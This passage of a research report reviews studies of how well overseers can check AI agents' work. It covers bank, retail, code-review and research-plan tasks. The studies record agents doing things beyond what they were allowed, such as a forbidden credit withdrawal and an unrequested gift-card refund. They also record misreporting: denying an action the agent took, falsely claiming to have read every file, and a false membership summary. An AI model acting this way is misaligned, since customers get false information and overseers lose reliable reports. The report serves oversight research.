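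The step-by-step judge did badly on another fault, an invented promise in the reply. It flagged only 9 of 50 such runs, even though nothing in the record supported the promise. Eight of the nine runs it flagged contained the same invented sentence.

These faults were artificial, and some were unusually easy to find. In 75 of the 200 runs with an unchanged reply, the amount it stated differed from the amount refunded. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged every correct run as faulty even with the full log.

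### A bank agent that denied its own action

An agent can also do something forbidden and tell the customer that it refused. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested this in a simulated retail bank with a long operations manual. Four open models each handled 156 cases in each of five software setups, for a total of 3,120 episodes. A program scored each episode from the actions the agent had executed and the messages it had sent, and found 287 violations.

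One of the bank's rules lets customers withdraw from a consumer credit agreement within 14 days, counted from the day after signing. The simulation is set on 26 October 2026, so a customer who signed on 11 October is one day past the 25 October deadline. In a typical violation, the agent still calls the function that processes the withdrawal, and the bank's system carries it out.

The customer then asks for an exception because the deadline has only just passed. The agent replies that the withdrawal period has expired and that it cannot process the request. An overseer who read only the conversation would see a polite, correct refusal, but the action log shows that the withdrawal has already gone through.

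Two LLM judges looked for contradictions between the messages and the executed actions. They agreed that the agent had denied its own action in 26.1% of the 287 violations, or about 75 cases. The judge that flagged denials more readily put the figure at 41.3%. Huyut labeled 100 episodes without seeing the judges' labels. On denials, the labels on which both judges agreed matched Huyut's with a kappa of 0.81.

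The size of the effect is uncertain because the customer's second message was scripted. It asked for an exception regardless of what the agent had said or done, which implied that the agent had already refused. Huyut warns that this may have prompted the denial. Even so, the agent gave the customer false information about their account.

Denials were most common in a setup where the model wrote its actions and its message in a single reply, occurring in 41.3% of the violations there. In several episodes, the model listed the withdrawal, then corrected its date calculation while writing the message, but the software carried out the withdrawal anyway.

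Claims of actions that the agent never took, by contrast, appeared in only 0.1% of episodes. This doesn't contradict Advani, because the studies measured different things. Tools in Huyut's bank always worked, so an agent couldn't mistake a failed transfer for a completed one. Huyut also looked for claims with no matching action, while Advani's label includes actions that the agent took but got wrong.

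The action log helps only if the reader can apply the rule. In one of the five setups, a second copy of the agent's model reviewed every action before the software executed it. This reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of episodes, but the share of credit-withdrawal cases handled correctly stayed at 66.7%. The reviewer had the relevant evidence, but Huyut thinks it probably made the same mistake with the dates as the agent.

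### Claims about files read

People who ask an agent to review a set of documents may have only its report to judge how thorough it was. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on five such tasks, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within each model's context window. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files and asked the agents to state how they had scoped the review.

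A program used the tool log to determine which files each agent had read. It counted a file as read if the agent had seen just one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A language model then compared each agent's report with the list of files that agent had read.

| What happened | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
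|---|---|---|
| The agent read from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It missed files and admitted that the review was incomplete | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| It missed files and didn't mention this | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It missed files but claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

When a review was incomplete, the agent's report was misleading 80.4% of the time. In 52.8% of incomplete reviews the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in 27.5% it didn't mention that it hadn't. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. A reader who assumed a review was complete whenever the report didn't admit otherwise would have been wrong 63% of the time.

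Agents that admitted they had not reviewed every file still missed the most defects, but their readers knew the review was incomplete and could ask for the remaining files. Readers who were falsely told that the review was complete had no reason to ask.

Delegation did not solve the problem. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to use sub-agents and barred others from using them. Delegation increased the share of runs that covered every file. But among the reviews that remained incomplete, 83 to 100% of the reports were still misleading, depending on the model.

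Overseers therefore need the sub-agents' logs as well as the main agent's report. The extra logs seem unlikely to confuse a judge. When Sheshanarayana and Goli hid steps and then restored them, only 5.2% of the verdicts that had stayed correct without those steps became wrong.

A file log can prove that an agent skipped a file, but not that it understood a file it opened. Among runs that read from every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. Agents also failed to report about 17% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read.

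These rates probably don't apply to simpler reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, because agents did not reliably overclaim on smaller sets of files. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which could bias the comparison between models.

### Right outcomes reached by forbidden procedures

A run can pass a check of its final state even though the agent broke the rules, as Yao and colleagues concede. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*, and they looked for it in τ-bench. A judge based on GPT-5 read each transcript alongside the company's policy and the correct solution. It checked, among other things, whether the agent had followed the policy, reported data accurately and respected the customer's wishes.

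| Agent | Retail: correct outcome | Retail: also no violation | Airline: correct outcome | Airline: also no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. In retail, Mistral ranked above Kimi on outcomes alone but below it when violations counted.

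In one airline run, a customer, Mei Brown, falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. The agent looked up Brown's profile, which listed the membership as "regular". It then transferred the case to a human colleague with a summary calling Brown a Gold member. The run passed the benchmark because the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. The colleague could have relied on the summary and granted compensation that Brown was not entitled to.

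In another run, an agent made the correct change to a reservation but told the customer that a flight leaving at 11 p.m. would leave at 5 p.m. The customer had also asked for the refund as a travel certificate. When the system rejected this, the agent sent the money to a gift card without asking. The gift card matched the benchmark's expected result, so the final state looked perfect. A reader can find both faults by reading the action log alongside the conversation.

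Cao and colleagues examined all 131 airline runs that the judge had labelled corrupt successes and confirmed about 95% of the labels. They did not do the same for the successes that the judge had passed, so the judge may have missed violations there. The measure is also strict, since one inaccurate statement disqualifies a run, just as an unauthorised payment does.

A few cases resulted from faults in the benchmark. In one, a simulated customer approved a new booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make it. The benchmark passed the run. If the agent had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the benchmark would have failed it for changing the database.

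In regulated work, the violation is often something the agent failed to say. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who reports an unauthorised transaction by telephone. If the bank requires written confirmation, an American rule called Regulation E obliges it to tell the customer so and to provide the address where the confirmation should be sent. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one gives this notice.

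CXBench contains 120 tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other fields. Seven models attempted them, and 582 of the 840 runs reached the correct outcome. Only 116 of those also passed the checks on procedure, so 80.1% of the apparent successes involved a violation. In banking, 94.3% of runs reached the correct outcome, but only 5.7% passed the checks on both outcome and procedure.

Fixed rules checked things like the order of the steps, while an LLM judge decided whether the agent had given the necessary information. Of the 466 runs with a correct outcome but a faulty procedure, 329 were marked faulty only because of the judge's verdict, so the result depends heavily on whether the judge was right.

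Yu and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with one expert's on 120 runs and found 88.3% agreement. The expert confirmed 83 of the judge's 87 failing verdicts but rejected 10 of its 33 passing ones. These figures may overstate the judge's accuracy, because the researchers had used the same runs to improve it.

Some of the rules came from companies' usual procedures, so the 80.1% also isn't the share of these runs that broke the law. One insurance rule, which 47 of the 466 runs broke, required the agent to read a summary of the policy before checking whether the caller had authority to report a claim. The experts who reviewed the rules were software engineers, and Yu and colleagues did not get independent legal validation.

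## Can a reader tell whether code works and is fit to merge?

Before a change becomes part of a shared program, another programmer usually reads it and either accepts it or asks for corrections. This is called code review. Code is easier to check than a conversation with a bank customer, because researchers can plant a known flaw or run tests and then see what a reader missed. A patch is a set of changes to a program, merging a patch means making it part of the project, and maintainers are the people who decide what to merge.

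### Programmers looking for security flaws

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), asked 146 people, 105 of whom had worked as professional developers for at least three years, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Each reviewer saw one of two versions. One version pasted whatever the user typed as an employee number straight into a database query, so an attacker could type code that changed the query. This is SQL injection, a textbook vulnerability. The other version let employees buy extra days of holiday but didn't check that the number was positive, so someone who "bought" minus five days would receive money instead of paying it.

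Both flaws were visible in the code, so no evidence was missing. After the first review, the researchers told the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found it in the first review | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

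The warning helps to separate reviewers who missed the vulnerability because they weren't looking for one from those who couldn't find it even when they were. Twenty found it after the warning, but 60 still didn't. Some of the 20 might have found it just by reading the code a second time, since no group reread the code without a warning. Several reviewers who missed the unchecked quantity said they had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

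Reviewers who reviewed code more often were significantly better at finding the flaws, as were those who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. Reviewers with more years in the profession were not significantly better. This fits Kahneman and Klein's emphasis on practice, but colleagues may also ask people who are good at finding flaws to review more code.

Braz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Edmundson and colleagues (2013) in which manual security review was not very effective. None of the 30 developers found all seven known vulnerabilities in a small web application, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist, so some reviewers may find more flaws partly because they are quicker to report anything suspicious.

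### The effect of being told what to look for

In a later experiment reported in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly gave each of 150 reviewers one of four sets of instructions. The code they reviewed wrote sensitive information to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

| Instructions | Found the leak in the log | Found the weak password protection |
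|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Review it for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a general security checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a short checklist written for this code | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Asking reviewers to focus on security raised detection of the leak from 3% to 46% and of the weak password protection from 21% to 61%. Most of the difference must come from what the reviewers paid attention to, because they all saw the same code and received their instructions at random. Checklists did not significantly improve detection further, even when tailored to the two flaws.

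A large minority of reviewers still missed the password flaw after being told to look for security problems, and many of them said they lacked the knowledge to spot it. One reviewer with a checklist had considered MD5 and thought it was a good choice. A checklist can direct readers to the right line, but they still need to know enough to recognize the flaw.

The reviewers in both experiments were online volunteers, who may take less care than people responsible for a real product. In the 2021 experiment, only 76 of the 146 found the ordinary bug. But reviewers on real projects don't seem to focus on security either. A study that Braz and colleagues cite found that about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, concerned possible security flaws.

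An overseer asked whether an agent's code "looks good" is in much the same position as the reviewers who received no special instructions. Mohammadi's judge of refund runs also found more faults when told to check each step. Asking a more specific question is an easy improvement, but it helps only with the kinds of flaw that someone thought to ask about.

### LLM judges that don't run the code

LLM judges can also assess code by reading it. In *JudgeBench*, an early test of this, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write several solutions to each of a set of programming-contest problems and ran tests to find out which were correct. They then paired a correct solution with an incorrect one and asked a judge to pick the correct one. The judge saw each pair twice, in both orders, and got no credit if it contradicted itself, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score only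 25%.

Tan and colleagues also asked four of the models to solve the same problems themselves.

| Model | Solved the coding problem | Picked the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 26% |

All four models were better at solving the coding problems than at judging solutions. In mathematics the opposite was true. GPT-4o solved 59% of problems but picked the correct solution 75% of the time. So a model that can write a program can't necessarily spot the mistake in someone else's. The coding comparison exaggerates the difference, however, because a judge had to be right twice and a solver only once.

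Models that reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, judged all 42 coding pairs correctly. With so few pairs, its true error rate could still have been as high as about 7%, but the early results for GPT-4o are clearly weak evidence about current judges.

CodeJudgeBench, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, used similar pairs to compare how well 26 judges assess written code, code repairs and tests. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of LLM judges in software engineering, concludes from this and related work that judges can approximate human preferences on average, but their decisions vary with the model, task format and prompt wording.

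Choosing between two programs is also easier than deciding whether to accept one, because the judge knows that exactly one of the two is correct. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) instead asked judges to grade programs. They were good at spotting code so flawed that a developer should discard it, and in most cases these verdicts had a correlation above 0.75 with the truth (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). But they were poor at telling which working programs were well written, and they tended to grade programs too low. Without a definition of quality, a judge may point out superficial flaws, such as missing comments, and overlook structural ones.

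A judge may do better if it has a correct solution for comparison. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), a judge based on Gemini 3 Pro received each contest problem with a correct explanation of how to solve it and another model's written plan. Its verdicts on whether the plans were correct closely matched an expert's. But a programmer can still implement a correct plan incorrectly, and someone who asks an agent to repair a program rarely has a correct repair to compare with.

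Contest programs are short and self-contained, but a repair to a large project may fail because of how it interacts with files that the patch doesn't show. It may be impossible to find such a fault from the patch alone. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that judging repairs without running them takes few resources but can be less reliable, and that style may influence the verdict. Running tests requires a working copy of the project, and the tests themselves may be poor.

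### Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

A patch can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the program's maintainers. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study of how often this happens. The study used the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified.

METR recruited four active maintainers of open-source projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier.

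METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from people. They read the patches on GitHub, the website where projects normally review code, and either accepted each one or requested changes and gave a reason. They couldn't run the tests or the usual automatic style checks, because these no longer worked on old versions of the projects. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader built from tests.

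The maintainers accepted about 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR treated this as the highest score a model could reasonably get and divided each model's merge rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches merged would score 34 / 68, or 50%. Merge rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below test scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it.

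The average scores follow from these two gaps. If *T* is the percentage of tasks on which the AI patches passed the tests and *M* is the percentage on which the maintainers would merge them, then

*T* − *M* = 34.9

*T* − *M* / 0.68 = 24.2

which gives an *M* of about 23 and a *T* of about 58. The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. Dividing 39 by 68 gives 57%, which is why METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged even after adjustment.

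The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject acceptable AI patches as often as they rejected the human ones. It is also imprecise, because with only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. That range would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

### Why the maintainers rejected patches

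Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as being needlessly long or ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others because they thought the patch would break other code. The most serious category was a fault in core function, meaning that the patch passed the tests but contained bugs or didn't fix the reported problem.

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more core functionality faults in its passing patches. Many more of Claude Opus 4's patches had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on those problems. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

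Rejected patches were often more than a few finishing touches away from being acceptable. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. About 85% of the human patches reached 80% on this scale. When METR used 80% as the pass mark instead of acceptance, the AI models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

Estimates of what a model can do depend greatly on the standard for success. METR estimated the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but about 8 minutes when it meant satisfying the maintainers. These estimates are rough because the benchmark contains few very short or very long tasks.

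### What expert readers can and can't establish

The study suggests that expert readers can find faults that tests miss. A side check on 31 AI patches that had failed the tests suggests that these readers can also recognise code that doesn't work. The patches covered 27 problems, and the maintainers approved a patch for only one problem. If the maintainers had been unable to tell failing patches from passing ones, they would have approved about 12 of the 31 (39%). METR did not choose these patches at random, so the result may not be typical.

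But expert readers also disagree with one another. The maintainers rejected about 15 of the 47 human patches that earlier reviewers on the same projects had accepted. Standards may have risen since then, or the earlier reviewers may have missed something, but METR thinks personal judgement also affects the final decision. A single maintainer's rejection is therefore weak evidence that a patch is bad. METR also didn't measure how many of the reported faults were real, since it used the maintainers' decisions as the standard.

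The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the large gap for pytest could reflect a strict maintainer as easily as bad patches.

METR warns against reading the results as a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might solve many of the quality problems. The study covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, uses a single software setup for the agents, and includes no models released since late 2025. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches from their projects' history, or guessed from the style that a patch came from an AI.

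Merge rates appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence. The difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

In a smaller 2025 study, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. Those tasks were much harder. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. The earlier study also had no human baseline and did not blind its reviewers, so its results aren't directly comparable.

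### When the tests are wrong

Other researchers have also found incorrect patches that pass the benchmark's tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis which found that 12.75% of 251 patches by an early GPT-4-based agent were incorrect but passed. Another study found that an average of 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were incorrect. METR's maintainers rejected a much larger share of passing patches, partly because a correct patch can still be badly written.

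Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the tasks.

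| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of implementation that the task doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the task doesn't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, agents had to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, include certain information in its diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so an agent that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed. Another task described one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a patch that had fixed three. Agents often fixed the fault described and failed because of the other two.

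OpenAI had already paid experts to remove such tasks when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and 500 remained. The later audit found that about 82 of those (16%) were faulty, without examining the 362 that o3 solved consistently. The original experts could see the tests and descriptions, but the later reviewers also knew that a capable model kept failing these tasks, so they knew where to look. The warning about a vulnerability in Braz and colleagues' experiment helped reviewers in much the same way.

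The audit is compatible with METR's finding that maintainers approved a failing patch for only one problem in 27. OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and a faulty test can still reject bad patches. With only 27 problems, METR's result is also consistent with a true rate as high as 19%.

Some models passed faulty tests because they had seen the solutions in training. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of Django, the software it was repairing. A reader could see from the full transcript, but not from the test result alone, that the model was drawing on its memory.

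OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later withdrew this advice. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Investigator agents that could run the tests and open the project's files then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinion before they saw the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

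The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and so allow an incomplete repair to pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. A missing test may be harder to notice than a bad one, because the reviewer has to work out what the tests should have covered.

When a transcript shows that all tests passed, an overseer still can't be sure the code works, because the agent may have written the tests itself. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWEPatchTest* that even tests that fail on the original program and pass on a correct repair can accept a wrong patch or reject a different correct one. To address this, they built a benchmark that runs agents' tests on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. A reader who sees a test fail before a repair and pass afterwards knows that the repair changed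 something relevant, but not whether it is correct or complete.

### How FrontierCode measures readiness to merge

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the software company Cognition, is meant to predict whether a maintainer would merge a patch, without having to ask a maintainer each time. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. The basic method dates from the first version in June, which *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote a rubric for each one, with criteria that combine running the code and reading it.

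| Question | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | It runs tests written for the task |
| Does the patch meet the project's technical requirements? | It runs build, style and other commands |
| Do the agent's own tests detect the problem? | It runs them on the original program, where they should fail |
| Did the agent change only what it needed to? | It compares the changed files and lines with set limits |
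| Is the code well written? | An LLM judge reads the changes with a specific criterion in mind |

For complex tasks, a language model can adapt the tests to the agent's solution before the benchmark runs them. This keeps correct patches from failing just because they use a different function name, as happened in the pylint task.

Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed even one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

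In one task, the agent had to write a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program behaved correctly because the helper also printed there, but if someone later changed the helper to print somewhere else, the warning would be split between two places. The maintainer had made this a reason to block the merge. A reader who understood the helper's purpose could detect the problem, but a test of the program's output would not.

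Each rubric's author tried to get a deliberately wrong solution past it, and wrote a valid alternative solution to check that the rubric accepted it. The author then wrote four solutions of different quality to check that their scores were suitably spread out. These steps should help the LLM judge, since it receives a specific criterion instead of having to decide what good code is.

It is less clear how much more accurate the grading is than in older benchmarks. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere in the announcement the 81% refers to all grading errors, including correct solutions marked as failures. They base the figure on an analysis of agents' runs, not a comparison with maintainers' decisions about the same patches.

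In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the next version, which uses the same combination of tests and maintainers' rubrics. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest in its comparison.

A rubric applies the same criteria to every patch, which removes some of the inconsistency of human review, but it can make one maintainer's preferences permanent. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so another maintainer of the same project might still accept a patch that fails a FrontierCode blocker.

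## Can a reader tell whether a lab protocol or research plan will work?

A test can check a program in minutes, but a research plan or laboratory protocol (the written instructions for an experiment) can take weeks to carry out. Researchers therefore have to judge many plans just by reading them. Unlike reviewers of finished code, they are judging work that hasn't been done yet, so no record can contain all the evidence they need.

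### Research ideas before and after someone carried them out

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether experts' opinions of research ideas hold up once someone has tried them. The ideas came from an earlier study, in which researchers and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed new ways of prompting language models. Experts scored the proposals without knowing who had written them. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the researchers' ideas to 43 people with research experience. Each person carried out one idea, spending 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

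| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the experiments, experts rated the AI's written ideas significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures. After the experiments, the AI's ideas scored lower than the human ones on all four, though with only 43 ideas these differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure. The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and by 0.63 for human ones.

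The early scores were also a poor guide to which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the experiments was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For effectiveness, the closest measure of whether a method works, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.02. These figures are imprecise, and the true correlation for the effectiveness of AI ideas could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Disagreement among reviewers would also lower the correlations, even if a careful reading of a proposal were quite informative.

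### Why the scores fell

Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and scored it accordingly. One wrote that a proposal would be worth publishing if the experiments showed significant improvements. After the experiments, almost all reviewers considered the results. They also criticised missing comparisons with other methods, high computing costs and poor generalisability, which the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

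Only some of these errors came from missing evidence. A proposal can't show how much a method will improve results, but it may well show that the method is expensive or that the planned comparison is too weak. The finished experiments seem to have drawn reviewers' attention to faults already in the proposals. A quick search would have revealed other faults. One AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist, and another on two datasets that lacked the necessary information about speakers. The people who tried to carry out the ideas discovered both problems.

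There is little sign that the scores fell because people carried out the AI's ideas badly. They made about three changes to each idea in both groups, all to details of the experiments, and reviewers rated the two groups about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. In six AI ideas, they replaced the planned evaluation by people with an automatic one to save time and money. For one of these, a reviewer of the proposal had praised the planned analysis with native speakers as a possible major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. Excluding all six ideas did not change the conclusions.

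The study has other limits. All the ideas concerned prompting and had to be feasible within three months. The AI's ideas came from a model released in 2024. The later scores are still opinions, though better informed, and reviewers may hold a finished paper to a higher standard than a proposal. That would explain why human ideas lost 0.63 points overall while keeping nearly the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness.

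LLM judges may also overrate untested ideas. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) gave a judge 26 pairs of ideas, each containing the version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. The judge rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting it retrieve other documents did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but nobody had tested them, so the judge could not look up their results.

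### Predicting machine-learning results

Readers may do better if they have to predict a specific result instead of giving a general opinion. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to predict the effects of changes to machine-learning programs from eight past Kaggle competitions. Three of the models had proposed and made the changes, trying to improve the score in half of the cases and worsen it in the other half. Each of the five models then read the task, the existing program and its score, the idea and the exact code changes, and predicted the new score.

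Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task, so they could combine results from all eight tasks. They analysed 269 ideas. In the table, R² measures how closely the predicted changes follow the actual ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The slope is how much the predicted change rises, on average, when the actual change is 1σ higher.

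| Model | R² | Slope | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

These predictions can help researchers decide what to try first. Under a simple statistical model, the idea a judge ranks highest has, on average, √R² of the best idea's advantage over the average idea. For Opus 5.5, that is √0.49, or 70%. If researchers have time to test only one of many ideas, Opus's choice would be much better than a random one, but they would still have to run the experiment to find out whether it worked.

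Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes, because all the slopes are below 1. But a forecaster with incomplete information should predict less extreme changes than actually occur, since part of any large change is a surprise. An overseer has the prediction and wants to know the result, so the slope of actual changes against predicted ones is more useful. The two slopes multiply to R², which gives

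slope of actual on predicted = R² / slope of predicted on actual

For Opus 5.5, this slope is 0.49 / 0.61, or 0.80. When its prediction was 1σ higher, the actual change was only about 0.8σ higher on average. By this measure, its predictions were slightly too extreme. Kimi K3's slope was 0.62, so its predictions were more extreme still.

The share of directions the models got right probably overstates how well they would judge real research, because a change meant to make a program worse may be easier to recognise than a sincere but failed attempt to improve it. Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for a program that detects toxic comments but 0.39 for one that identifies dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 to 0.02.

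More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest, with the same information in the prompt, so at the lowest setting it failed to use some of the evidence it had. Removing the code changes from the prompt seemed to make the three strongest models less accurate, though most differences were within the margin of error. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas.

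### Predicting results in the natural sciences

Experiments in physics, chemistry and biology seem harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers could predict the outcome of a real experiment from a description of it and of what the researchers had measured. The 405 questions came from papers published after March 2025, so that models would not know the results from their training. Some were multiple choice, and others required a number or a written answer.

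The 15 models answered between 14% and 26% of questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. Stronger models have since replaced some of those tested, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so current models may do better. Giving the models background knowledge selected by experts raised their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average, which suggests that a lack of facts from earlier papers was not the main difficulty.

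The experts and the models both rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' ratings were a much better guide to whether their predictions were right. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the outcomes they considered least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their rating.

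Since the experts' average accuracy was about 20%, they could have reached 80% on at most about a fifth of the questions. Experts therefore can't predict the results of most experiments from a description, but they can usefully judge which ones they can predict. An overseer could approve a plan from its description alone if an expert considers its outcome highly predictable, and ask for a small trial otherwise. The overseer could not rely on these models' ratings to make that decision.

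### Novices in a laboratory

A good protocol can still fail because the person following it lacks the skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help beginners do laboratory work. Of 153 people with little laboratory experience, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading LLMs from three companies, and the other 76 to use the internet but no LLMs. They worked without human guidance in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

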